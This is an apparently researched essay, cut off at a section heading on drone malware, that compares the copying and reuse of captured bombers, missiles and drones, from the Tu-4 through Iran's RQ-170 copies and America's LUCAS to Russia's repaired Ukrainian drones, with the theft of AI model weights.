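# Captured and repurposed autonomous systems and the security of AI model weights

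## How hard was it to copy captured aircraft and missiles?

### The B-29 and the Tu-4

States have long put captured weapons to their own use, either by operating them or by building copies. Something similar could happen to an AI model, because a thief who copied its files could run it for purposes its developer never intended. The Soviet Tu-4 bomber is the usual example of building new units after studying a captured one. It was a copy of the American B-29 Superfortress, the heaviest bomber of its day, which had pressurised cabins, remotely aimed guns and a powerful but troublesome new engine. In *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), Walter Boyne, a former director of the National Air and Space Museum, puts the cost of the B-29 programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union asked for 120 B-29s as wartime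 aid, but the United States ignored the request.

Four B-29s then reached the Soviet Union by accident. On July 29, 1944, a B-29 named Ramp Tramp was damaged in a raid on Manchuria and made a forced landing at Vladivostok. Two more later landed near the city and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It later let them escape through Iran but kept the aircraft.

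Soviet airmen tested the three flyable bombers from January to July 1945. In June, Stalin, unhappy with the late and under-equipped bomber that Andrei Tupolev's design bureau was working on, ordered the bureau to copy the B-29 within two years. The copy had to be exact, because changing one part would force changes in neighbouring parts and the factories would lose track. Tupolev also had a personal reason to follow the order exactly, because he had already spent years as a prisoner on an absurd treason charge and the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, was watching the programme.

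Of the four aircraft, engineers kept Ramp Tramp flying, grounded Ding Hao! as a reference, and stripped the crashed Cait Paomat II for parts. They dismantled the fourth, the General H. H. Arnold Special, in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They measured, photographed, weighed and described every piece, and worked out what it was made of. Draughtsmen turned these records into metric drawings, and hundreds of factories had to learn to make the parts.

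The engineers could not make an exact copy, partly because American metal sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills could not roll it to those sizes. For every aluminium part, they had to work out how strong it needed to be, then choose between a slightly thicker, heavier metric sheet and a slightly thinner, weaker one. Thousands of such choices could easily have made the bomber too heavy to be useful, but the finished aircraft came within one percent of its target weight.

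For other parts of the Tu-4, Soviet engineers used their own designs instead of copying the B-29's. Soviet firms had for years built engines under licence from Wright, which made the B-29's engine, and they had a suitable engine of their own, the 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK, though it suffered from some of the same fires. Soviet 23 mm cannon replaced the American machine guns. An article on the Tu-4 at the technology site Hackaday, which is shaky on the wider war, reports that Soviet industry had to remake more than 100,000 components, that test pilots complained that the clear nose panels distorted their view, and that agents bought tyres on the Western war-surplus market because no Soviet factory could make them.

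The fire-control system was probably the hardest part to copy. A pressurised cabin cannot have large openings for gunners, so the B-29 used General Electric analogue computers to aim its turrets from a distance. Tupolev's people reproduced the system even though Soviet industry had never made many of the switches and parts inside.

The first Tu-4 left the Kazan factory on February 28, 1947 and flew on May 19, about 23 months after Stalin's order. In August, three Tu-4s flew over an air show in Moscow. Western observers thought these were the missing B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version that no American factory had built. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270 Tu-4s in service.

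Copying certainly saved time, around three years if Hackaday's figure of about five years for a Soviet-designed equivalent is right. Whether it saved money is much less clear. Boyne writes that the Soviet Union, like the United States, spent more on this bomber than on any earlier aviation project. The designers had a finished aircraft to copy, but the Soviet Union still had to equip the plants and teach thousands of workers new skills, on shifts of 12 to 14 hours, seven days a week.

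The Tu-4 gave the Soviet Union a way to deliver atomic weapons years earlier than it otherwise could have, though the aircraft never fought a decisive battle. It made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb in October 1951. Boyne thinks its largest effect was on Soviet industry, which had to modernise from the design bureaus down to the smallest supplier to build it.

Meanwhile, Ramp Tramp kept flying for almost a decade as a Soviet test aircraft. Among other things, it carried an experimental rocket plane aloft and released it. This was direct reuse of the captured object itself, which required no metric conversion or new factories but gave the Soviet Union only one bomber.

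### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The Sidewinder is an American heat-seeking air-to-air missile. On September 24, 1958, during the fighting over the Taiwan Strait, Taiwanese pilots fired early Sidewinders at Chinese MiG-17 fighters, the first successful use of guided air-to-air missiles in combat. According to the familiar story, one missile hit a MiG but failed to explode, the pilot flew home with it stuck in the airframe, and China gave it to the Soviet Union. The Soviets had their own version, the K-13, in service by about 1960.

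No one seriously disputes that the K-13 is a copy of the Sidewinder, since the two missiles share their layout and working principles down to small details. It is less certain how the sample reached Moscow. The account of the lodged missile comes from later recollections and many retellings, often without a source, as in a reader's comment under the Hackaday article. In other accounts, the Chinese picked up an unexploded missile from the ground, or the Soviet Union got plans from Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for it. These could all be partly true. If the plans did arrive, the K-13 is weaker evidence of what engineers can learn from a captured object alone.

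The K-13's use in combat is better established than its origin. North Vietnamese MiG-21s shot down American aircraft with it during the Vietnam War. Within a decade of the Taiwan Strait fighting, the United States was losing crews to a copy of its own missile, which never happened with the Tu-4.

The Sidewinder was easier to copy because it was simple. It was small and had few moving parts, and its electronics were on the scale of a household radio. A country that already made fighters and radios could study the missile and see how it worked.

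### The argument that copying has become harder

Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College and Mauro Gilli of ETH Zurich think the same approach would mostly not work on modern weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), they dispute the common assumption in their field that a rising power can let its rival pay for the research and then copy the results cheaply. They accept that this worked in the early twentieth century but argue that weapons have since become too complex for it to work now.

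They measure complexity partly by counting components and lines of code. By their figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 100,000 parts of the Tu-4, so people are evidently counting different things. Software has grown faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35. Every added part can conflict with the others, and the work of finding and fixing those conflicts grows much faster than the number of parts.

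They derive two obstacles from this. The first is what economists call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, machine tools, test ranges and trained people a country needs to use someone else's design. A century ago, ordinary industry supplied most of this. Rolls-Royce was delivering a good aircraft engine within a year of starting to make them. Modern weapons need equipment that has no civilian use. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them. Three screw heads that protrude less than an eighth of an inch from the surface of a stealth aircraft are enough to make it visible to radar.

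The other obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and organisations have not written down. An engineer with thirty years in a factory may know that one part will be easier to make than another but be unable to explain why. The Gillis quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." No single person holds enough tacit knowledge to matter, either. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring only a small part of what they knew.

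A country can struggle to copy even its own technology. The United States once made a material, codenamed Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads. When it wanted more in the 1990s and 2000s, it found few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew how to make the material had left. Recovering the method took ten years and more than $90 million.

In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli listed common problems with stolen designs. The designs may be out of date, or contain instructions that look wrong to anyone who was not there when the designers settled on them. They may also leave out how to produce a particular material or how to make the parts work together. For example, a perfect component can still corrode because of the metal next to it.

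### Battleships and stealth fighters

To test the theory, Gilli and Gilli compare a successful imitation from the old era with a difficult one from the new era. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship armed entirely with big guns that made every earlier battleship obsolete. Germany was badly placed to respond, because it had little more than a decade of serious experience in building warships, and the head of its navy, Admiral Tirpitz, had held back research on turbines and ignored intelligence about the new design. It still caught up in three to five years. Krupp, the German steelmaker, was producing six-inch armour about as good as eight-inch British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

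China struggled to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005, despite advantages that should have made the task easier. Hackers working for China took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers between 2007 and 2011, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, hired engineers from Western firms, and had decades of help from Russian and Israeli industry. Its J-20 entered service in 2017. The Gillis list its faults: small forward wings that make it easier to see on radar, trouble with its flight-control software, and stopgap engines that could not sustain supersonic flight efficiently. The engine meant for it had exploded in a ground test in 2015. China also had trouble copying older Russian fighters. At one point, the engines in its version of the Su-27 reportedly needed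 an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the original.

They also think China saved little. The J-20 took about twenty years, as the F-22 had. They put the J-20's unit cost at $100–120 million, against $143 million for the F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but those figures give 16 to 30 percent.

The comparison is good evidence that stolen blueprints do not produce an equal aircraft, but weaker evidence that imitation is no longer worthwhile. When China started on the J-20 in the late 1990s, it had only built combat aircraft to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, while the designers of the F-22 had already worked on two generations of stealth aircraft. China got fairly close to the F-22 in the same number of years despite starting much further behind. That looks like a considerable gain, and at least part of it must have come from imitation. The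 comparison also has only one case from each era, and a battleship and a stealth fighter differ in many ways besides their date.

A later study reached a similar conclusion to the Gillis'. Reynolds (2024), in *Leapfrogs and Shortcuts*, a US Air Force thesis, examined three illegal transfers of American military technology to China between the 1980s and the early 2010s. China saved time and money but took on more risk of other kinds, and it did not match the performance of the American original in any of the three cases. Three is still a small number of cases, but they are different from the ones the Gillis studied.

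### The objections

Robert Farley, an American political scientist, pointed out that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of every other country. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little, because a stealth aircraft has to avoid detection and a few loose fasteners can expose it to radar. They also noted that stealth has spread slowly. A Soviet physicist published the theory of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, but more than half a century later no other country had fielded an equal of the American F-22.

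The reply is convincing for a duel between two stealth fighters, but it has little bearing on other uses of a copy. The Tu-4 only had to get through with an atomic bomb to be a threat, whether or not it could outfly the newest American bomber. By June 2026, 19FortyFive's *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters...* (2026) had made a similar argument about fighters, that China is building enough of them not to need parity. The Gillis' evidence on the J-20 stops in early 2019, so their list of its faults describes the aircraft at that time.

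The Gillis say the objection they heard most often is that a state with enough political will can copy anything. Mauro Gilli told Gady that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but that its best ones were still blowing up on the test stand for reasons its engineers could not find. Money and orders had been enough for Stalin, but the Gillis argue that the same Soviet methods had stopped working by the 1970s because the technology had changed.

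Horowitz, Pasandideh and the Gillis (2019) formally debated imitation and rising powers in *Correspondence*, an exchange of letters in *International Security*. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, had long held the opposing view to the Gillis. Their original article cites him as one of the scholars who think specific technologies are fairly easy to copy, and quotes his warning that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of his *The Diffusion of Military Power* sums up his account of how military innovations spread as a theory of "adoption capacity". States need money and the ability to reorganise themselves around the new weapon, and getting the hardware is not where most of them fail.

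Gilli and Gilli argue that commercial industry helps much less with copying weapons than it used to. Nobody sells stealth coatings to airlines, and no civilian firm owns machine tools as precise as those that make fighter engines. That seems right for fighters, but it leaves open what happens with a technology that commercial firms lead. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz allowed that military uses of AI might prove harder to build from commercial AI than many people expect, which would favour whoever built them first.

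Both camps can cite China's overall record. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a report by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, credits the absorption of foreign technology with most of the Chinese military's current capabilities. It also names the difficulty of copying advanced systems as one of the method's limits, and China found those systems slow and expensive to copy.

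An imitator can also fail to learn how the owner uses the weapon. Major Derek Ecklebe, a US Air Force officer who studied Chinese writing on American stealth, told Military Times that Chinese assessments often diverge "from technical reality and operational practice" (*China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons*, 2026). American planners treat stealth as one element among several and combine it with tactics and mission planning, which can't be learned from a wreck. Ecklebe works for an American military institute, so he may have some home bias.

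### What changes when the thing is a file

Most of the obstacles that the Gillis describe arise in turning a design into a working object. Somebody has to roll the sheet metal, cast the turbine blade and tighten the screws, and the people who know how work for the other side. A captor who takes an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do, has nothing to manufacture. The thousandth digital copy is as good as the first, so the objections about machine tools, materials and workmanship don't apply to the file. Chips are still hard to make, but the captor can run the file on chips that somebody else has made.

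The objection about incomplete blueprints doesn't apply to model weights either. Drawings of a fighter leave out some details, but a file of weights is the working model once it is loaded onto suitable chips with suitable software. Ramp Tramp is therefore a closer parallel than the Tu-4, because the captor uses the original and never needs to understand why the designers built it as they did. But the Soviet Union had to choose between flying a B-29 and taking it apart, and it could not turn one into 270 without two years of national effort. Making many copies of a file of weights takes little more work than using the file once.

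An exact copy of a weapon's software comes with the debugging already done. The Gillis treat software as the hardest part of a modern weapon to imitate, but that difficulty lies in writing it from scratch. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) mentions an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-22's software would start out with about 10,000 defects for its makers to find. The F-22's flight-control program is protected mainly by being useless without an F-22, since its developers fitted it to that one airframe. Model weights also need particular hardware and supporting code, but the hardware is a commercial product that many organisations own.

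A captor can run a copied model without tacit knowledge, but still needs it to build a successor or to work out why the model fails at something and fix it. As Fogbank showed, having a finished product, even one's own, does not bring the ability to make another. The Soviet Union came out of the Tu-4 programme with a modern aircraft industry because the copying was so hard that every factory had to learn something. Copying a file teaches the copier almost nothing, so a thief of weights could end up with a better product than Tupolev had while learning far less.

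A copied weapon also becomes outdated, because it matches the original as it was on the day of capture while the original's owner develops newer versions. The Gillis' point about second place applies to a stolen model to the extent that its new holder uses it against somebody with a newer one. Against anybody else, an older copy may work well, as the K-13 did.

The Gillis expected AI to make imitation even harder, because autonomy adds complexity to both software and hardware. Their forecast is about weapons that contain AI, which somebody still has to build and integrate, and does not cover a model that a captor can copy whole. Horowitz's assumption that the technology is easy to acquire is almost literally true of such a model, and under his theory the difficulty lies in paying to use it and reorganising around it.

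## Which captured drones have been copied and used against their makers?

In the clearest case of a state copying an enemy's drone and using it against its maker, the United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026 with LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that American engineers had copied from Iran's Shahed-136. Iran is better known for this practice because it has displayed captured American drones and copies of them since 2011, but outside evidence supports only part of what it has announced. Iran's captures also help test the argument that complexity protects a weapon, because Iran says it obtained both an advanced stealth aircraft and a very simple surveillance drone within about a year.

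### How Iran got the RQ-170

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a jet-powered reconnaissance drone made by the American firm Lockheed Martin. It is a flying wing, with no tail or separate body, which helps it avoid radar. In early December 2011 the CIA lost one over north-eastern Iran, and Iranian forces recovered it near the city of Kashmar. Iranian television then showed an aircraft that looked largely intact. President Obama asked for it back, but Iran refused.

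Iran and the United States never agreed on how the RQ-170 came down. Iran announced that a cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone in flight and landed it. An Iranian engineer later told reporters that his side had jammed the control link and then used false navigation signals, a technique called spoofing, to make the drone land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials cited a malfunction and said they had no sign of hostile fire. Some said that the drone had broken into three pieces, and that Iran had reassembled it and painted over the damage. American engineers objected to the spoofing claim, saying that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal.

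Neither government had much reason to be candid. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, thought the airframe's condition ruled out an engine or navigation failure, leaving either an electronic attack or a glitch in the command-and-control system. A glitch would still be a malfunction, so the airframe's condition can't settle the dispute. The cause hardly matters for copying, since Iran had the aircraft either way.

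Dick Cheney, the former vice president, said that Obama should have ordered an air strike to destroy the drone on the ground. That would at least have been possible with an aircraft, whereas the owner of a stolen file cannot know how many copies there are or where to find them.

Iran also said it had read everything stored on board, and in 2013 it broadcast footage that it said came from the drone, including a landing at Kandahar in Afghanistan. American officials doubted there was much to find, because the drone had safeguards in case it malfunctioned. If the footage is genuine, the safeguards did not erase everything.

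### What the copies kept and lacked

In May 2014 Iranian television showed what it called a reverse-engineered RQ-170. People familiar with the original thought it was a mock-up that could not fly. Iran claimed a successful test flight that November, about three years after capturing the original. The Pentagon called the copy inferior.

This work produced two aircraft. The Shahed 171 Simorgh is a full-size copy with a jet engine, which Iran modified to carry guided missiles. Iran said in 2014 that it would have four in service by the following March, and Iranian television showed one flying in October 2016. The Shahed 191 Saeqeh, revealed in 2016, is about 60 percent of the size of the RQ-170. According to Iran, it cruises at 300 km/h, can fly for four and a half hours and carries two small missiles. Iran had built about ten by 2019 and planned to have fifty.

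The copies kept the RQ-170's shape, but much less is known about what else Iran reproduced. When Iran first exhibited the Saeqeh, it had no visible camera or targeting system, and some early examples lacked the front air intake. A 2019 version had a propeller and carried its weapons externally, both of which can make an aircraft easier to detect by radar. The Saeqeh takes off from a rack on a vehicle speeding down a runway and lands on skids. No public evidence shows that Iran reproduced the RQ-170's coatings, sensors or data links, which were probably its most valuable parts. IISS, a defence think tank in London, judged in 2026 that Iran's tactical and medium-altitude drones generally remain inferior to American, Israeli or Turkish ones.

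The RQ-170 was a spy aircraft, but Iran took the part of the design that it could reproduce and used it to build light bombers.

The best evidence that a copy worked comes from Israel. In February 2018 the Israeli military shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israeli airspace during fighting on the Syrian border, more than six years after Iran captured the RQ-170. Tomer Bar, an Israeli air force general, called the drone quite advanced and said it imitated Western technology, and Israeli media traced its design to the RQ-170. Some reports identified it as the larger Simorgh, but it was probably a Saeqeh. Israel had the wreckage, so this identification, unlike others, did not depend on Iran's word. Iran said later that year that it had also used Saeqehs to attack Islamic State in eastern Syria.

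### Why Iran could copy the ScanEagle in months

The ScanEagle is a small propeller-driven surveillance drone made by Insitu, a subsidiary of Boeing. On December 4, 2012, Iran said it had captured one over the Persian Gulf. The US Navy replied that none of its ScanEagles were missing, but other countries in the region also flew them. *Covert US-Iran war bubbles over with claims of drone capture*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy took the capture as proof of "full intelligence supremacy". It also points out that Iran had an interest in showing its enemies that it could intercept their aircraft.

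Less than two weeks later, Iran raised its claim to three ScanEagles and said it was already mass-producing a copy. It presented the copy, the Yasir, in late September 2013. In October it gave one to the head of the Russian air force, and in November one was filmed over Damascus. So Iran had a working copy in the field within a year of the announced capture. Development may have taken longer, because if Iran did capture earlier ScanEagles, its engineers could have started with those.

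The ScanEagle was quick to copy mainly because it is a simple drone. The Yasir weighs under 20 kg and has a wingspan of about three metres, slightly less than the ScanEagle's. One small engine drives a two-bladed propeller, and the drone flies at 120 km/h, so no part has to withstand great heat or high speed. It carries a camera and does not rely on stealth, so a slightly rough surface does no harm.

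Iran also had engineers with the experience to copy a captured drone. It had been developing drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s. *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the American think tank CSIS, recounts that universities, military institutes and volunteers did much of the early work by fitting cameras to radio-controlled aircraft. Engineers with that background would recognise most of what was inside a ScanEagle.

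The Yasir's designers did not try to copy the ScanEagle exactly. They gave it twin booms and an upside-down V-shaped tail, which the ScanEagle lacks. Changes like these are less risky than they were on the Tu-4 because such a small aircraft has few other parts that they could affect.

Iran passed the Yasir on to Syria and to allied militias in Iraq, one of which received six. Syrian rebels shot down at least three. Iran has said the drone can carry explosives, but there is no well-documented case of anyone using one against American forces.

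### From an Israeli drone to the Shahed to LUCAS

The Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone, which flies to a target and explodes there. According to CSIS, Iran's Shahed Aviation Industries copied the Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radar stations, and added satellite navigation to make the Shahed-131. The Shahed-136 is a longer-range version with a bigger frame and a stronger engine. The engines are based on British and German designs and consist largely of commercial-grade parts. Iran sent Shaheds to Russia for use in Ukraine, and Russia now builds its own version, the Geran. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, puts the output of one Russian factory at up to 5,500 a month.

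It is not entirely clear how the United States got the Shahed it copied. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America" (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As “Indispensable” By U.S. Admiral*). There, he said, it got a "Made in America" label before the United States fired it at the Iranians. In a video address reported by Sandboxx, a military news site, he also said the Americans had improved the drones. But FlightGlobal mentions reports that Ukrainian forces recovered the Shahed in question, while SOFX, a special-operations news site, writes that the United States captured a damaged one "a few years ago". These accounts would fit together if Ukraine found the drone and handed it over, though "we captured it" would then slightly overstate the American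 role.

SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, built the copy, LUCAS. It also sells a Shahed lookalike called the FLM 136 as a target for air-defence training, and Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, thinks LUCAS is most likely an armed version of it. SOAA's *The Rise of America’s LUCAS Drone* gives a development time of 18 months. That figure may exclude earlier work on the target drone, and it certainly excludes the time between the capture and the decision to build a weapon.

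The Pentagon showed LUCAS to the public in July 2025. In December, CENTCOM announced a first squadron in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025), and two weeks later a crew launched a LUCAS from a warship. In *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, Simkins (2026) reported that CENTCOM had confirmed LUCAS flew in the opening strikes on Iran on February 28. The operation's announced targets included command centres, air defences, airfields, and launch sites for missiles and drones.

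A Pentagon fact sheet that FlightGlobal quotes gives LUCAS a range of 434 nautical miles (804 km) and a price of $10,000 to $55,000. The usual figure is $35,000, the same as Simkins's average for an Iranian Shahed. LUCAS is therefore no cheaper than the drone it copies, but it costs far less than an American Tomahawk cruise missile, which costs $2 million or more. The FLM 136 can carry 40 pounds and is much lighter than the Shahed, so LUCAS is probably also a smaller weapon.

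The Americans added mostly communications and software. Stone, Jeans and Roulette reported for Reuters that the Pentagon paired LUCAS with satellite links from Viasat and SpaceX during development, but they could not find out which links the drones used over Iran. A startup called Noda supplied the program that controls the drones. According to the Open Source Munitions Portal, an archive of weapon photographs, the drones can also join a mesh network, in which each one passes messages to the others in flight.

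According to The Washington Times (2026), LUCAS can also finish its route and strike without human oversight if an enemy jams its signals. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told the newspaper that LUCAS has some autonomous functions but that this does not make it an autonomous weapon system. When senators asked how LUCAS uses AI, the general responsible said he could answer only in a classified setting.

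American engineers could presumably have designed a drone like the Shahed at any time. Iran had shown that a slow, cheap drone was worth building in large numbers, and Russia had tested the idea in Ukraine at enormous scale. The American military then had to buy such a weapon and form a unit to fly it, which fits Horowitz's view that reorganising around a new weapon is harder than getting the hardware. The government owns the design, so it could hire other manufacturers. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* reported plans for large-scale production of LUCAS.

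Even a good copy of such a drone may soon be outdated. After visiting factories in Ukraine, Senator Jeanne Shaheen told a hearing that manufacturers there revise their drones every two weeks, while the Americans were talking about a six-month schedule.

LUCAS drones have in turn fallen into other hands. Altman describes a video from March 2026 said to show one in Iraq, largely intact, with its satellite antenna hanging from a cable. In October, DeCamp's *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (2026) reported that Iran claimed to have shot one down over the port of Bandar Abbas, after another in July. Iranian state media published a photograph of wreckage, but the United States had not confirmed the loss. Press TV's *Iranian Army shoots down US LUCAS drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported a further claim in November. Iran probably has at least some pieces, given how many of the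 drones the United States has fired at it. The American electronics are of more interest than the airframe, which would teach Iranian engineers little because the design began with them.

### Iran's captures in 2026

In the best-documented capture of 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on September 8 that they had seized an uncrewed American submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz (Ali and Brock, 2026, Reuters). CENTCOM confirmed that it had lost one, blamed a malfunction, and described the vehicle as an older model with no sensitive data or classified sonar on board (*IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*, The Maritime Executive).

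The vehicle was a Dive-LD, made by the American company Anduril, which says it can work for up to ten days at a time. In Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026), Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says that Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems" but would run into defences in the software. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy expects the vehicle to help Iran improve its own designs. An Iranian embassy joked online that its reverse engineers would unbox the vehicle the next morning, but the joke and the two experts' forecasts are little evidence that Iran has copied it.

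The evidence about the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed surveillance drone, is mainly about losses. A US official said Iran had shot down 30 of them by early July, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). These losses were expensive, at roughly $20 million to $40 million per drone, but a drone hit by a missile is much less useful to an engineer than one that has landed.

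In November, RT en Español's *FOTOS* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, carried pictures of two American drones that Iran said it had taken control of and forced down safely. Later that month, Press TV's *Iranian security forces capture intruding drone intact in Sistan and Baluchestan* (2026) made a similar claim about a drone in the south-east of the country. Both outlets are state media relaying Iranian claims. Pictures can show that Iran holds an airframe but, as with the RQ-170, not why it came down.

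Iran also claimed in October to have recovered an American target drone intact. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggests the Americans may have flown it to provoke Iran's air defences and collect intelligence on how they respond. A target drone contains little secret technology, but it could still be worth copying, since LUCAS seems to have been developed from one.

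### Which copies were used against their makers

The table gives the same five facts about each drone.

| Captured or copied drone | What the copier had | What it built | Time taken | Copy compared with the original | Used against the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-170 (US) | One aircraft, largely intact | Shahed 171 and 191 | About 3 years to a claimed flight | Similar shape, added weapons, no evidence of equal stealth | No known case; one entered Israel |
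| ScanEagle (US) | One to three, by Iran's account | Yasir | Under 10 months, as announced | Similar size, different tail | No known case |
| Harpy (Israel) | Not publicly clear | Shahed-131, then 136 | Not publicly clear | Satellite navigation; the 136 is larger | Yes |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | A damaged drone, reportedly | LUCAS | About 18 months | Lighter, with better communications | Yes |
| Dive-LD (US) | One vehicle, intact by Iran's account | Nothing shown so far | – | – | No |

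LUCAS is the only one of these cases with good evidence of all three steps: a captured drone, a copy and an attack on the maker. Iran has used the Shahed extensively against Israel, which made the Harpy, but by then Iran had changed the guidance, engine and size, and it may have worked from something other than a captured Harpy. The Saeqeh's target in 2018 was an ally of the country that designed the original, not that country itself.

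Both of the drones that were copied and used against their makers are cheap, expendable and easy to build in large numbers. This partly supports the argument about complexity, but the Yasir is simpler than either of them and apparently never attacked American forces, perhaps because Iran wanted it for surveillance. Opportunity also mattered, since Iran and the United States spent most of these years short of open war and Iran had few occasions to use a copy against American forces.

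There is no good evidence in any of these cases that the copier ran the original's software. According to Cooper, the Americans removed the Shahed's internal components and installed their own communications and control program. Iran built flying wings but did not show that it could reproduce the systems that flew the RQ-170. The copiers took the body of the machine and supplied their own controls, whereas someone who steals a model's weights takes the part that makes the decisions and runs it on hardware from elsewhere.

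## Can a captured drone be reused or redirected without being copied?

Russian troops repair captured Ukrainian drones and fly them against Ukraine, so a captor can benefit from a drone without learning to build one. False navigation signals can also push a drone off course while it is still flying for its owner. In 2026, people on both the Russian and Ukrainian sides described opening the software of an autonomous drone that the other side had flown. This is the closest that captured hardware comes to stolen model weights. Nearly all the evidence comes from Russia, Ukraine or their supporters, and its quality varies widely.

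### Repairing drones and flying them again

The war leaves a huge supply of fallen drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month, and the Molniya is just one model of cheap Russian drone. Jamming also brings down many drones by cutting the radio link to the pilot, and their motors and electronics may still work afterward.

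In May 2026 a Russian officer told TASS, the Russian state news agency, about a laboratory in occupied Donetsk that builds FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an on-board camera. The officer said the laboratory sorts through about 1,500 captured Ukrainian drones every 15 days and gets 300 to 400 working ones from them. Technicians most often keep circuit boards, motors and pieces of frame, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russians turn captured Ukrainian drones into 'Frankenstein' weapons and send them back* (2026). One team takes the drones apart, another updates the firmware, the software built into the electronics, so that the drones work on Russian radio frequencies, and a third assembles the finished drones and trains pilots to fly them.

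This one laboratory could probably meet far less than the quarter of Russia's needs that RBC-Ukraine and Litnarovych's *Russia Is Running Low on Drone Parts* both suggest. They base that estimate on Russia launching more than 1,000 attack drones a week, but 300 to 400 drones in 15 days is only 140 to 190 a week, less than a fifth of 1,000. The 1,000 also can't include every kind of attack drone if Ukraine really shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month.

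Life.ru's *Разведчики ВС РФ модернизируют трофейную технику украинской армии* (2026) describes another such workshop, where a Russian reconnaissance battalion takes captured drones apart, studies the electronics and adapts them for its own use.

Larger drones are worth repairing whole. The Vampire, made by the Ukrainian firm SkyFall, is a six-rotor bomber that carries up to 15 kg. A Russian technician told the state agency RIA Novosti that his side had restored more than 170 of them since January 2025, according to Российская газета's *Что вообще происходит* (2026). He said captured Vampires were lying around at first, and the technicians had to work out how to launch and control them. He also described an intercepted radio conversation in which Ukrainian soldiers could not understand why their own Vampire was dropping anti-tank mines on them.

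The count of 170 comes from one soldier, but Ukrainian reporting supports the general picture. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Become Dependent on Repairing Captured Ukrainian VAMPIRE Bomber Drones*, a Russian repair trade has been growing since 2024, and a Canadian analyst found a Russian catalogue of 3D-printed spare parts for the Vampire. The catalogue suggests that Russians are repairing more than a handful of these drones. The workshops replace damaged parts and work on flight stability, software and the control channels.

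Militarnyi attributes the trade to Russia's failure to build enough heavy drones. By repairing captured Vampires, Russia gets a drone it can't yet match, without the years of factory-building that the Tu-4 required. But it can get them only as fast as Ukraine loses them, and 170 in a year and a half is about nine a month.

To reuse a captured drone, small or large, an army has to change the firmware and the control link, which determine who can fly it. The motors and frame work equally well for either army.

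Ukraine studies Russian drones too. For *Що бачить російський дрон*, Матюшенко visited a Ukrainian electronic-warfare workshop that examines the design, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost nonstop. UNITED24 Media describes drones that volunteers copied from captured Russian ones, at about a third of the cost of comparable systems. These examples of study and copying give little indication of how many Russian drones Ukraine has flown again.

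A repaired drone also still looks like it belongs to the country that built it. Beskrestnov alleges, in remarks that prm.ua published, that Russia is restoring Ukrainian drones to stage provocations in other countries. The article mentions a drone with Ukrainian inscriptions that exploded in Moldova on June 8, 2026, during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Inscriptions can show who built or handled a drone but not who launched it, so the allegation remains unproved.

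### The malware said to be in Ukrainian drones

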